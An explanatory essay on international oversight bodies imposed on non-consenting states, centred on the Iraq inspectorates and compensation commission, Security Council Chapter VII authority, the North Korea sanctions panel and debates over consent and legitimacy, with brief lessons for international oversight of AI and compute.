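# International Oversight Bodies Imposed on Non-Consenting States: Legitimacy, Funding and Lessons for AI

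## What an imposed oversight body is

An imposed oversight body is an international body with authority to inspect, monitor or administer a state that did not freely agree to that authority. The state may have lost a war, or it may have joined an organisation whose later decisions bind it even if it objects. Imposed bodies are the exception, since most international inspectors work under treaties that the inspected government chose to sign. The fullest record of imposed oversight comes from Iraq, where UN bodies searched for weapons, supervised their destruction and awarded compensation between 1991 and 2022. Iraqi oil revenue funded much of this.

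Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out in early 1991. On 3 April, the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Iraq had to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear-weapon material and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to admit inspectors to the sites it declared and to other sites the inspectors chose. Twelve members voted for these terms, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. On 17 June, the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 699 (1991)*, which made the Iraqi government liable for the full cost of the disarmament work.

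State consent is a state's free agreement to be bound by a rule or supervised by a body. A state that has not joined a treaty is a non-party to it and is generally not bound by it. Verification means using inspections, monitoring or other evidence to check whether a state keeps its obligations. It includes both routine visits to declared reactors and searches of military camps.

Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the Council bind states and order sanctions or force. It covers threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression, as the UK's Iraq Inquiry notes in *Advice on the legal basis for military action*. The Council invoked it for Resolution 687.

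Coerced revenue is money that outsiders take from the overseen state without its free agreement and use to pay for the body or for related claims. In Iraq's case, the money came from oil sales. According to the Arms Control Association's *Relevant UN Security Council Resolutions*, the UN held the proceeds in an escrow account under a programme that the Council created in 1995. An escrow account is held by a third party, who releases the money only for agreed purposes.

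### Four degrees of non-consent

States fall short of freely agreeing to oversight in different ways, and each gives the overseers a different claim on the state. Iraq provides examples of three of the four degrees of non-consent below.

Acceptance under military defeat looks most like ordinary consent on paper. The government agrees to a particular body on particular terms, but it does so because refusal would leave it at war with an enemy that has already beaten it. Iraq accepted Resolution 687 on 6 April 1991, three days after the Security Council voted to make a formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq's acceptance.

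A binding Security Council decision needs no answer. Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and decades later the Council may use that general promise to set up an inspectorate that the state rejects outright. Iraq, a member since 1945, met this within months of the ceasefire. On 11 October 1991 the Council approved plans for long-term monitoring in Resolution 715, and the plans obliged Iraq to take whatever inspectors the UN designated. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, a record kept by the UN Special Commission that ran most of the inspections, Iraq called the plans unlawful and was not ready to comply. The obligation stood regardless. (The example is not perfectly clean. Resolution 687 had announced that monitoring plans would follow, so Iraq had in a sense already accepted them, unseen.)

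Market exclusion means denying trade, finance or technology to states that stay outside a regime or fail its standards. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its members to ban trade in those chemicals with states that have not joined. A non-party remains legally free to stay out but loses suppliers and customers. A trade ban does not give inspectors access to its territory, so market exclusion is better understood as pressure to consent than as a replacement for consent. How freely a state agrees depends on what it would lose by refusing. A large economy with its own producers can refuse without much harm, while a small one with no other supplier may find the choice hard to distinguish from an order.

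When oversight is imposed by force, inspectors do not need the state to let them in. After a US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003 and overthrew Saddam Hussein's government, the Iraq Survey Group, a team working alongside the coalition's troops, visited suspected weapons sites, read captured documents and gathered information from former officials. It produced its findings for the US Director of Central Intelligence, so it was not an international body in the full sense. But it did the inspectors' job, and when it started, no Iraqi government was in a position to admit it or turn it away. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) reports that the US representative told the Council the group had shown that Iraq had no significant stockpile of weapons of mass destruction.

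### Why Iraq's acceptance does not settle the matter

In Resolution 687, the Security Council "decides that Iraq shall unconditionally accept" the destruction of its weapons. The resolution is hard to call an agreement because the Council ordered Iraq to accept.

The case that Iraq nonetheless consented rests on unusually formal documents. On 11 April 1991 the president of the UN Security Council wrote to Iraq's ambassador that Iraq had given its irrevocable and unqualified acceptance. He noted that Iraq's National Assembly had also accepted, and that the Revolutionary Command Council, the country's top governing organ, had made the decision binding in Iraqi law. The ceasefire was therefore in effect. In May, according to a United Nations chronology, an exchange of letters between the UN Secretary-General and Iraq's foreign minister on the inspectors' rights and immunities came into force.

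In the UN's Spanish text, *Cartas idénticas de fecha 6 de abril de 1991*, Iraq's acceptance letter runs to six pages, and Foreign Minister Ahmed Hussein used nearly all of them to attack the resolution. He called it an unprecedented assault on Iraqi sovereignty and objected that the Council had fixed Iraq's border with Kuwait instead of leaving it to the two states. He also complained that Iraq had to pay for the damage it did but had no claim for the bombing of its own power stations and water systems. He wrote only at the end that Iraq had no alternative but to accept. The word "irrevocable" does not appear in the letter, but according to the Council president, Iraq's ambassador confirmed at a meeting two days later that the acceptance was irrevocable. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Saturday, April 6, 1991* quotes the speaker of the National Assembly calling the resolution unjust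 and saying that there was "no other choice than to accept it".

Refusal would have had severe consequences for Iraq. Foreign troops still held part of its territory, and the Council had made both their departure and the end of the embargo on Iraqi exports conditional on steps laid down in the resolution.

International law voids consent given under this kind of pressure only in limited cases. Article 51 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, *Coercion of a Representative of a State*, denies legal effect to consent obtained by threatening the state's representative. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone threatened Iraq's diplomats in person. Article 52 covers threats against the state itself, but it voids a treaty only if the threat or use of force violated the principles of the Charter, and the coalition had fought with the Council's authorisation. This limit is practical,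 because no settlement with a defeated aggressor would hold if defeat alone voided a treaty.

UN Security Council Resolution 687 is not a treaty. The peace-agreements database PA-X classifies it as a "unilateral document" with the Security Council as its only party. According to an article in The Conversation, nobody negotiated the resolution, and it was a condition for ending hostilities. Under Chapter VII, its duties bound Iraq even without Baghdad's letter of acceptance, which brought the ceasefire into effect.

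Iraq's acceptance can therefore be legally valid without being state consent as defined above, which requires free agreement. By that standard, Iraq did not consent in April 1991. The best evidence is Hussein's letter, though a government in Iraq's position had good reason to put its reluctance on record.

The label also had consequences. The UN Compensation Commission, which ruled on claims arising from the invasion, treated Iraq's liability as settled. Its final report, transmitted in *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022), says that the Security Council had established Iraq's liability and that Iraq had expressly accepted it. The report gives this as a reason why the Commission worked as a claims administration, without the elaborate adversarial process of a court. Iraq's acceptance under duress thus helped to limit its chances to contest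 claims. In 2003 the British government argued that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire terms had revived the Security Council's 1990 authorisation to use force, a reading that most international lawyers reject.

It also helps to consider consent separately for each obligation, because one agency can inspect a country partly with its consent and partly without it. Iraq had been a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons since 1969, and under it the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. According to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), those facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. The search for everything else was imposed. That search stopped when the UN's inspectors left Iraq in 1998, but according to a document published by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA continued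 to check the remaining nuclear material every year under the safeguards agreement Iraq had accepted.

### The Iraq bodies

Four bodies carried out the Council's decisions on weapons and compensation.

| Body | Who created it | What it did | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) | Security Council, Resolution 687, 3 April 1991 | Inspected for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, supervised their destruction, monitored for rearmament | Inspectors left in December 1998; the Council replaced it in December 1999 |
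| IAEA Action Team, from December 2002 the Iraq Nuclear Verification Office | IAEA Director General Hans Blix, 15 April 1991, at the Council's request | Traced, removed or destroyed nuclear-weapon material and equipment, then monitored | Council ended the mandate on 29 June 2007 |
| UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) | Security Council, Resolution 1284, 17 December 1999 | Took over UNSCOM's tasks; inspected from November 2002 to March 2003 | Council ended the mandate on 29 June 2007 |
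| UN Compensation Commission | Security Council, Resolutions 687 and 692, April and May 1991 | Decided claims for losses from the invasion and paid them out of a share of Iraq's oil revenue | Mandate ended on 22 February 2022; closed on 31 December 2022 |

The division of labour between UNSCOM and the IAEA was deliberate. The Action Team could inspect the nuclear sites that Iraq declared, but only UNSCOM could designate undeclared ones. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, gives two reasons in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team*. The IAEA answers to a board and a general conference of its member states, a structure ill suited to running coercive searches. The Council also wanted the most sensitive decision, which undeclared sites to inspect, to stay with an organ under its own supervision. Blix also kept the Action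 Team outside the IAEA's ordinary safeguards department. The team began, by Thorne's account, with a leader, three senior professionals and two clerical staff in an empty office, and a month later it sent 35 inspectors to Iraq.

UNMOVIC was created partly to fix the problems of its predecessor, UNSCOM, which had ended amid allegations that it had served as cover for American spying. Unlike UNSCOM's staff, UNMOVIC's were UN employees, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002). By then the Security Council was divided. Eleven members voted to create UNMOVIC while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). UNMOVIC then waited almost three years to enter Iraq. In under four months there, it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted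 its weapons programmes. The inspectors withdrew in March 2003, just before the invasion, and never returned, though UNMOVIC continued to exist for four more years.

The Compensation Commission, which ruled on claims against Iraq, held power over the country for longer than any of the weapons inspectorates. Its Governing Council always had the same member governments as the Security Council. The Commission received about 2.7 million claims, in which claimants sought $352 billion, and awarded $52.4 billion to roughly 1.5 million claimants, according to Gaffey and to the UN Compensation Commission's *Closure of the United Nations Compensation Commission* (2022). Before it closed, it returned what was left in its fund to the Iraqi government.

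### Questions for a designer

Anyone who wants to build another such body has to work through problems the Council faced in 1991. That includes people who now propose international oversight of advanced AI and of compute, the processing power AI models run on.

An imposed oversight body first needs authority, because without it inspectors have no right to enter the state. The UN Security Council could act against Iraq because none of its five permanent members used a veto. The same route seems unlikely to work against a permanent member or a state that one of them protects. A designer who cannot count on the Council has to identify another source of authority.

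Even when the Council has the legal power to impose an oversight body, it still has to justify doing so. Hussein complained in his letter that the Council was disarming Iraq while leaving Israel's nuclear weapons alone, and the resolution's legal validity does not answer that charge of selective treatment. Other states may agree with the charge, and an embargo depends on their cooperation.

An imposed oversight body also needs funding. Coerced revenue spares the sponsors the cost, but it works only if the overseen state has income that outsiders can intercept, as they could with Iraqi oil. The usual alternatives are assessed contributions, which member states owe to an organisation under a fixed scale, and voluntary contributions, which donors choose to make and may stop. Each of these sources gives someone control over the flow of money to the body.

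A state may accept an oversight body and still not comply with it. Iraq accepted the inspectors in April 1991 and by late June was refusing them entry to a military camp. The body's designers have to decide what happens when a state refuses access, and who has the authority to carry out that response.

Accountability is the easiest question to put off, because at first everyone is focused on the overseen state. Someone has to check the inspectors' conduct and accounts, and someone has to be able to declare their work finished. In Iraq, only a new Security Council vote could end the inspectors' mandate. When the Council voted in 2007, Russia abstained because UNMOVIC had never officially certified that the file should be closed.

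## Finding legal authority over a state that has not agreed

### What a treaty can do to outsiders

States usually create international inspectorates by treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, an obligation arises for a third state only if the parties intend to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. If fifty governments agreed by treaty to open every large data centre in the world to their inspectors, the treaty would not oblige a fifty-first government that had not accepted it to let them in.

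Article 38 allows for a treaty rule to become customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. This usually takes years, and a state that objects from the start can often escape the rule. Custom can also prohibit conduct much more easily than it can create an organisation with staff and a right of entry. Even a prohibition may not emerge, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may not have produced a customary ban on nuclear weapons after more than thirty years. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would leave the NPT, and according to Joyner (2009), in *Introductory Note to the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1874*, its withdrawal removed any obligation under treaty or custom not to build the bomb.

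Sponsors cannot obtain a valid treaty through the unlawful threat or use of force, because Article 52 makes such a treaty void. The convention treats this defect more severely than most others. Under Article 45, a state that discovers fraud or error in a treaty loses its right to complain if it carries on as though the treaty were valid, but this rule does not cover coercion. An overseen state could therefore live under an inspection treaty for twenty years before a new government argued that the treaty had been void all along. The sponsors could not keep even the less objectionable clauses, because Article 44 does not allow a coerced treaty to be split.

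Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, coercing a state into a treaty makes the treaty void only if the coercion involves force or the threat of force. At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of mostly developing countries wanted economic and political pressure to count as well, but they settled for a separate declaration condemning it. A treaty that a government signs under threat of a trade ban is therefore generally valid.

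Article 75 makes an exception for aggressor states, so the convention's rules do not block treaty obligations that such a state incurs through measures that conform to the UN Charter. The drafters had the defeated Axis powers in mind. Iraq in 1991 would probably have qualified too, but a state that had merely built something dangerous would not. The exception does not itself give anyone the power to impose obligations. Some body, most obviously the UN Security Council, has to establish that there was aggression and take lawful measures in response.

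### The Security Council route

The UN Security Council can bind an unwilling state because members consented to this power when they joined the UN. To use it, the designer of an oversight body has to meet several conditions in the UN Charter.

The target state should be a UN member, because only members promise, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Under Article 2(6), the UN "shall ensure" that non-members act in accordance with its principles as far as peace and security require. This places a duty on the UN, but lawyers disagree about whether it can also bind a state that never signed the Charter. The question rarely matters because the UN has 193 members, but Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is an exception. The UN treats it as part of China, so a Council order to member states would formally apply to Taiwan through Beijing,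 which does not govern the island.

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, which might seem to include weapons laboratories or data centres, but the bar does not apply to enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Before using Chapter VII, the Security Council must find under Article 39 that there is at least a threat to the peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, and the Council has interpreted the term broadly. In Resolution 1874, adopted in June 2009 after North Korea's second nuclear test, the Council reaffirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to peace. The Council can therefore treat the spread of a technology as a threat before anyone has used it.

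Article 41 then allows measures short of armed force, and Article 29 lets the UN Security Council set up subsidiary bodies. The Council's *Resolution 1284 (1999)* created UNMOVIC, the second Iraq inspectorate, as such a body. Provisions in which the Council "decides" something are normally binding, while those in which it "calls upon" or "urges" states to act usually leave them a choice. In Resolution 1284, the Council decided that Iraq must give UNMOVIC immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle it wished to inspect, and to officials it wished to interview.

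The Council went further with North Korea, demanding that it retract its withdrawal from the NPT. It also decided that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons, comply strictly with the obligations of NPT parties, and give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more access than its old safeguards agreement required. The NPT's own members could not have done this under Article 34. Joyner knew of no other case in which the Council had told a state to rejoin a treaty it had lawfully left, and he saw profound questions about whether it had the authority to do so. He noted that the Council was ordering one state to give up, possibly forever, weapons that at least eight others had, including all five permanent members. He also thought the Council was losing credibility by issuing orders it could not enforce. North Korea has since carried out four more nuclear tests.

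Under Article 103, a member's duties under the Charter prevail over conflicting duties under any other international agreement. An overseen state therefore cannot refuse inspectors by citing a secrecy agreement with an ally, and its trading partners can join an embargo despite their trade treaties with it.

A Chapter VII decision needs the votes of nine of the Security Council's fifteen members, and Article 27 requires these to include the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. In practice an abstention does not count as a veto, so Resolution 1284 passed although China, France and Russia all abstained. Article 27 also obliges a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in votes on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member may veto enforcement measures against itself. The Council therefore cannot impose an inspectorate on China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States,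 or on a state that any of the five is determined to protect. This limit comes close to ruling out the Council as the source of authority for a body overseeing frontier AI models, because the leading developers are American and Chinese.

### *Tadić* and bodies that the Charter does not mention

Article 41 gives examples of permitted measures, such as cutting trade, communications and diplomatic relations, but does not mention inspectorates or courts. In 1993 the Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) to try people for atrocities in the wars there. In 1995 judges considered whether the Council may create such bodies, after Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom Germany had arrested and handed over, challenged the tribunal's legality. He argued that only a treaty or an amendment of the Charter could have created it.

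The trial judges declined to rule on that argument, but the appeals judges took it up in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They accepted that they had no general power to review the Council, but held that any court must be able to check whether it has jurisdiction over a case. To do so, they had to examine whether the Council had acted lawfully.

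On the substance, the judges found that the Council has wide discretion but is bound by law, because it belongs to an organisation created by treaty. They found that there was plainly a threat to the peace, because a war was going on. They read the list of measures in Article 41 as illustrative, because the words "may include" introduce it and the article's only firm condition is that the measures do not involve armed force. Another objection was that the article covers only measures that states carry out, such as sanctions. The judges replied that if the UN can act through its members, it can all the more act through its own organs when it has the resources.

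Tadić also objected that the Council has no judicial powers and so could not pass any on. The judges answered that the Council had created the court as a tool for its own job of keeping the peace, and had not passed on any of its powers. The General Assembly, which has no military functions, had done much the same when it created a peacekeeping force for the Middle East in 1956. The judges also said that the legality of a measure does not depend on its success, so it did not matter whether the tribunal had brought peace.

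This reasoning extends fairly easily to an inspectorate, because if the Council may create a body that sends people to prison, creating one that counts centrifuges or chips is a smaller step. However, the judges refused to base the tribunal on Article 40, which covers provisional measures, partly because such measures are not enforcement and so remain subject to Article 2(7)'s protection of domestic jurisdiction. An inspectorate that the Council presented as a temporary holding measure would have the same weakness.

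*Tadić* is a good but not ideal precedent. The judges were ruling on the existence of their own court, and one of the five, Li Haopei, thought they should not have examined the question. They treated Chapter VII as an answer to the complaint about sovereignty, but added that Bosnia had approved of the tribunal and worked with it, which made the case easier than one about an inspectorate that the overseen state rejects. The Council has kept using the power. In 2007 it put an agreement on a tribunal for Lebanon into force even though Lebanon's parliament had not ratified it.

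### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) was created by a treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, but it can prosecute people from states that have not joined. The court may try anyone, whatever their nationality, for crimes on the territory of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction. In March 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. Russia is not a party to the statute. Ukraine was not one at the time either, but it had formally accepted the court's jurisdiction.

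The United States, also a non-party, has long objected that this amounts to binding outsiders by treaty. The standard reply is that the statute places duties on individuals, not on their governments. Ukraine could try the same crimes in its own courts, so it may let an international court do so instead. (Whether a sitting head of state has immunity is a separate dispute.) By the same logic, if a company from a non-party runs a data centre in a member state, the host state's consent would be enough to let inspectors in.

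Acting under Chapter VII, the Security Council can also refer a situation to the court when the state involved has not joined, as it did for Darfur in Sudan in 2005 and for Libya in 2011. Both resolutions obliged the government concerned to cooperate but denied the court UN money, leaving the costs to the court's members and any state that chose to contribute. The drafters of the Rome Statute had expected the UN to help pay, since Article 115 lists UN funds as a source of income, particularly for cases that the Council refers. It is also doubtful that the Council had the authority to deny UN funding, because Article 17 of the Charter gives the General Assembly control of the UN budget, but the clause has held in practice. China, Russia and the United States, none of which belongs to the court, thus let cases go ahead at other states' expense.

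The Council gave the court legal authority but little support. In December 2014 the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Council that she was suspending active investigations in Darfur because it had done so little to help, and that she would move her resources to other cases. Earlier that year Russia and China had vetoed a referral of Syria that the other thirteen members supported.

### What a veto does: the North Korea panel

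A veto can also close a body that already exists. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and set up a committee of its members to supervise them. In Resolution 1874 it added a Panel of Experts, at first with up to seven members. The panel later had eight, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The experts collected evidence of violations and recommended responses. The Council renewed their mandate unanimously for 14 years, about a year at a time.

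On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the next renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia's representative called the panel a weapon that served the West by printing biased information and complained that the sanctions had no end date. The US representative said Russia vetoed the renewal because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. The panel closed on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in place, as Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press. A veto now triggers a General Assembly debate, but under the Charter the Assembly can only recommend a remedy.

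The sanctions outlasted the panel because only the panel had an expiry date. Any permanent member can end a mandate that needs renewal by vetoing the renewal, or keep an open-ended one such as UNMOVIC's alive by vetoing its termination. The Council has sometimes used this deliberately. In Resolution 1284, it offered to suspend sanctions on Iraq, but they would return automatically five working days after a report of non-cooperation unless the Council decided otherwise. Britain, France and Germany used a similar mechanism in September 2025 to restore UN sanctions on Iran over Russian and Chinese objections.

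Eleven states, including the United States, South Korea, Japan and France, replaced the panel in October 2024 with a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN. The team's access is not very different from the panel's. The panel never had a right of entry like UNMOVIC's, and states were only "encouraged" to invite its experts to investigate, according to the UN's description of its mandate. But the panel's requests had the Council's backing, and the Council had urged all states to cooperate. The team depends on what its member governments know and on open sources. Before publishing *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team notified 35 countries, and it printed the replies that contained substantive new information. The report estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad in breach of the sanctions,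 a range that suggests how hard it is to count them from outside.

Neither body could give orders, so their authority differs in whom they answer to. The panel worked under the direction of the sanctions committee, whose members include Russia and China. The team answers only to its eleven governments, and it can publish findings that embarrass both countries. Its 2026 report places most of the workers in China and describes a Russian scheme that disguises labourers as students.

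The team's standing is weaker. North Korea's UN mission argued in January 2026 that a body outside the UN system cannot have international recognition, according to a Croatian news report, tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. In September it called the team a "ghost group" and its work unlawful interference, according to Hou (2026), *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*. The legal complaint is weak, because states need nobody's permission to share findings and publish them, and the team is checking obligations the Council has never lifted.

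The charge of partiality is stronger. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the eleven states and the European Union issued a statement praising the team's findings and welcoming new US, Australian and EU sanctions. The same governments therefore monitor violations, judge them and impose penalties. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, they urge the Council to restore the panel in its old form, so they evidently see the team as second best. But UN status would not end the complaint, since Russia said much the same about the panel.

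### Routes that avoid the Council

Sponsors who expect a veto can write a treaty whose members supply some essential good only to each other. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) suggests that states could enforce an AI agreement by denying chips to governments that violate it or stay outside. Chips suit this purpose because few firms make them and officials can count and track them. This is compatible with Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, since only the members take on duties. An outsider that joins to get chips has also validly consented, because Article 52 voids a treaty only if it was obtained by the threat or use of force.

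A state that refuses to join could argue that pressuring it to do so is unlawful. A 1986 ruling by the International Court of Justice weakens that argument, because it held that a US trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention. The state would have a stronger case under trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not discriminate between fellow members or ban exports to them, and a chip embargo does both. WTO rules exempt measures that states take to meet their UN Charter obligations on peace and security, so they would allow an embargo ordered by the UN Security Council. Without such an order, the states imposing the embargo would have to invoke their own essential security interests.

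That exception covers military supplies and emergencies in international relations, among other things. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that a government's own judgment that the exception applies is not final. A ban on chips for civilian use, imposed because a state refused to admit inspectors, would be hard to justify under it. The objection matters less in practice than it once did, because the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 and a government that loses can stall a ruling by appealing. Exclusion is still the easier of the two routes to defend in law, whatever its effect on the states it targets.

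The alternative is force under a claim of self-defence, which also needs no vote. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The legal objection is that building a reactor or training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but far fewer accept a right to destroy a capability that might become dangerous years later. Israel claimed such a right when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Practice has since become less clear. Israel and the United States both invoked self-defence for their attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the Council did not condemn the attacks, though an American veto would have blocked any condemnation.

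Even a good claim of self-defence would provide little oversight. A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Security Council immediately, and its right of self-defence lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. It gains no standing right to send inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the 2025 strikes, which left the attackers with less verification than before. Draft AI treaties that provide for force against states building forbidden systems face the same difficulties. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention would also void any inspection agreement that a government signed to stop an unlawful bombing campaign.

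## Judging whether authority without consent is legitimate

The Security Council had the legal power to order Iraq to admit inspectors. Whether Iraq had a moral reason to obey is a separate question, and so is whether other governments believed it had one. Writers on international institutions use "legitimacy" for both, and people who argue over an inspectorate often mean different things by it.

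*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) defines an institution as normatively legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing disobedience. An institution is sociologically legitimate if people widely believe it has this right. The right to rule also gives those under the rules a reason to comply that does not depend on what each rule requires. A club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to follow even the silly ones. Likewise, if the inspectorate was legitimate, a guard at an Iraqi factory who thought a search pointless still had a reason to open the gate.

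### Why belief matters

The political scientist Ian Hurd, in *After Anarchy* (2007), a book about the Security Council, treats legitimacy as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule or institution, as distinct from fear and self-interest, the other common reasons for obeying. In one of his cases, the Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 to make it hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya spent years telling other governments that its citizens would not get a fair trial in Britain or the United States, and offered a trial in a neutral country. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the sanctions unless the British and American governments agreed. By August both had accepted a trial in the Netherlands before Scottish judges. Many of the states that had to apply the sanctions had stopped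 seeing them as legitimate, although the Council's legal authority had not changed.

Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn, in a 2019 article on international organisations, define legitimacy as an audience's belief that an organisation exercises its authority appropriately, so a judgement of legitimacy has to specify the audience. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, likewise starts from the communities that must accept an institution's authority, and expects standards of legitimacy to differ between them. An imposed oversight body may never win over the government it inspects, but it needs that government's approval far less than it needs the approval of the neighbours and trading partners who enforce the sanctions behind it.

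People can be wrong about whether a body is legitimate. A government can persuade its allies that a fair inspectorate is a plot, and the sponsors of an abusive inspectorate can persuade their own voters that it is fair. A designer therefore also needs a way to judge whether a body deserves support.

### The case for requiring consent

Sovereign equality means that Luxembourg has the same legal standing as China. Requiring consent puts this equality into practice, because a small state's refusal to be bound has the same legal effect as a large one's. Under almost any other method of making rules, states with more people, money or military power would have more say.

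A state's people have a stronger claim against authority imposed without consent than the state itself does. *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (Besson 2016) defends the consent of democratic states as a way of giving their peoples an equal voice. Kumm (2016) describes a common view that sovereign states establish the framework in which citizens practise collective self-determination. If foreign officials decide which laboratories a country may run, its citizens lose control over a decision that affects them, and they cannot vote the officials out.

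Consent also protects weak states. Outsiders who could impose inspectors on any state would probably choose those that cannot retaliate, and the Security Council's record fits this expectation. *Against Consent* (Guzman, 2012) opposes the consent position but provides its best evidence. It cites a count of 477 Chapter VII resolutions since 1946 and notes that nearly all those aimed at particular states concerned small, weak or unpopular ones.

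Guzman adds two practical reasons for requiring consent. A state is more likely to keep a rule it has accepted, which matters in a system with almost no police. Unanimity is also the best available sign that a rule does more good than harm, since every government has preferred it to the alternatives.

The argument from self-determination is weakest where governments do not speak for their people. Nobody could infer what Iraqis wanted from whether Saddam Hussein signed or refused. States may also consent under pressure. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, argue that the consent of most states is already nominal. Guzman gives the example of the 1990s agreement on intellectual property, which developing countries resisted for years and then accepted when rich countries made it a condition of belonging to the WTO. They may have traded stricter patents for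 better market access, or they may have had to choose between giving in and losing their place in world trade.

Guzman also lists Iraq's acceptance of the 1991 ceasefire terms among the bargains enemies make to avoid further bloodshed. But almost any surrender looks better than more bombing, so Iraq's preference for the terms does not show that it agreed to them freely.

### The cost of letting one state refuse

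Guzman illustrates the drawback of a consent rule with an industrial state whose pollution harms its neighbour. Suppose the two share a river, and cleaner factories would cost the upriver state $40 million a year and spare the downriver one $100 million in damage. Together they would gain $60 million, but the upriver state would lose $40 million, so it refuses. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it helps someone and leaves nobody worse off, and a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose. A consent rule blocks every Kaldor-Hicks improvement that is not also a Pareto improvement, so it favours the status quo.

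The neighbour can get round this by paying the polluter between $40 million and $100 million to clean up, which is often feasible with two states. If fifty states share the damage, each would rather that the other forty-nine paid, and the polluter can hold out for more. Bargaining becomes much harder as the number of parties grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original world trade agreement after the Second World War. The round of talks that began in 2001 involved more than 150, and by 2012 Guzman thought it had almost certainly failed.

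The difficulty is greatest with global public goods, which are benefits that nobody can use up and from which nobody can exclude others. Fish stocks on the high seas pose a related problem, because a fleet that ignores the quotas can undo the other fleets' restraint. Disease control is similar, since each country pays for its own measures while the whole world benefits. In such cases a single holdout can spoil the result for the states that did agree.

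Guzman disputes the claim that international rules need consent to be legitimate, arguing that hardly anyone believes this about other kinds of government. A parliament that needed every member's vote to pass a law would look undemocratic, because it would give control to tiny minorities. He also argues that a rule can be useful even if it is often broken. Armies commit war crimes in nearly every war, yet the ban is worth having if it reduces their number.

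In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2017) says that the consensual structure of international law has always been somewhat precarious. Formal law often fails to provide the cooperation that states need, so governments turn to informal institutions, a shift that Krisch fears points towards more hierarchy. This is a problem for defenders of consent, because a veto over treaties does not protect a small state if powerful states settle the matter in an informal institution that it never joined.

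How well law made without consent works depends on the problem it addresses. *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer, 2008) examines cases from terrorism, the environment and human rights, and distinguishes a participation deficit, where states stay out, from a compliance deficit, where they break the rules. Binding unwilling states usually reduces the participation deficit but increases the compliance deficit. In some problems, however, a state does best by complying whatever the others do, and binding it without its consent then reduces both deficits. In others, the incentive to cheat is as strong as before. A government that wants a nuclear weapon will still want one after the Council has forbidden it, so a weapons inspectorate cannot rely on voluntary compliance.

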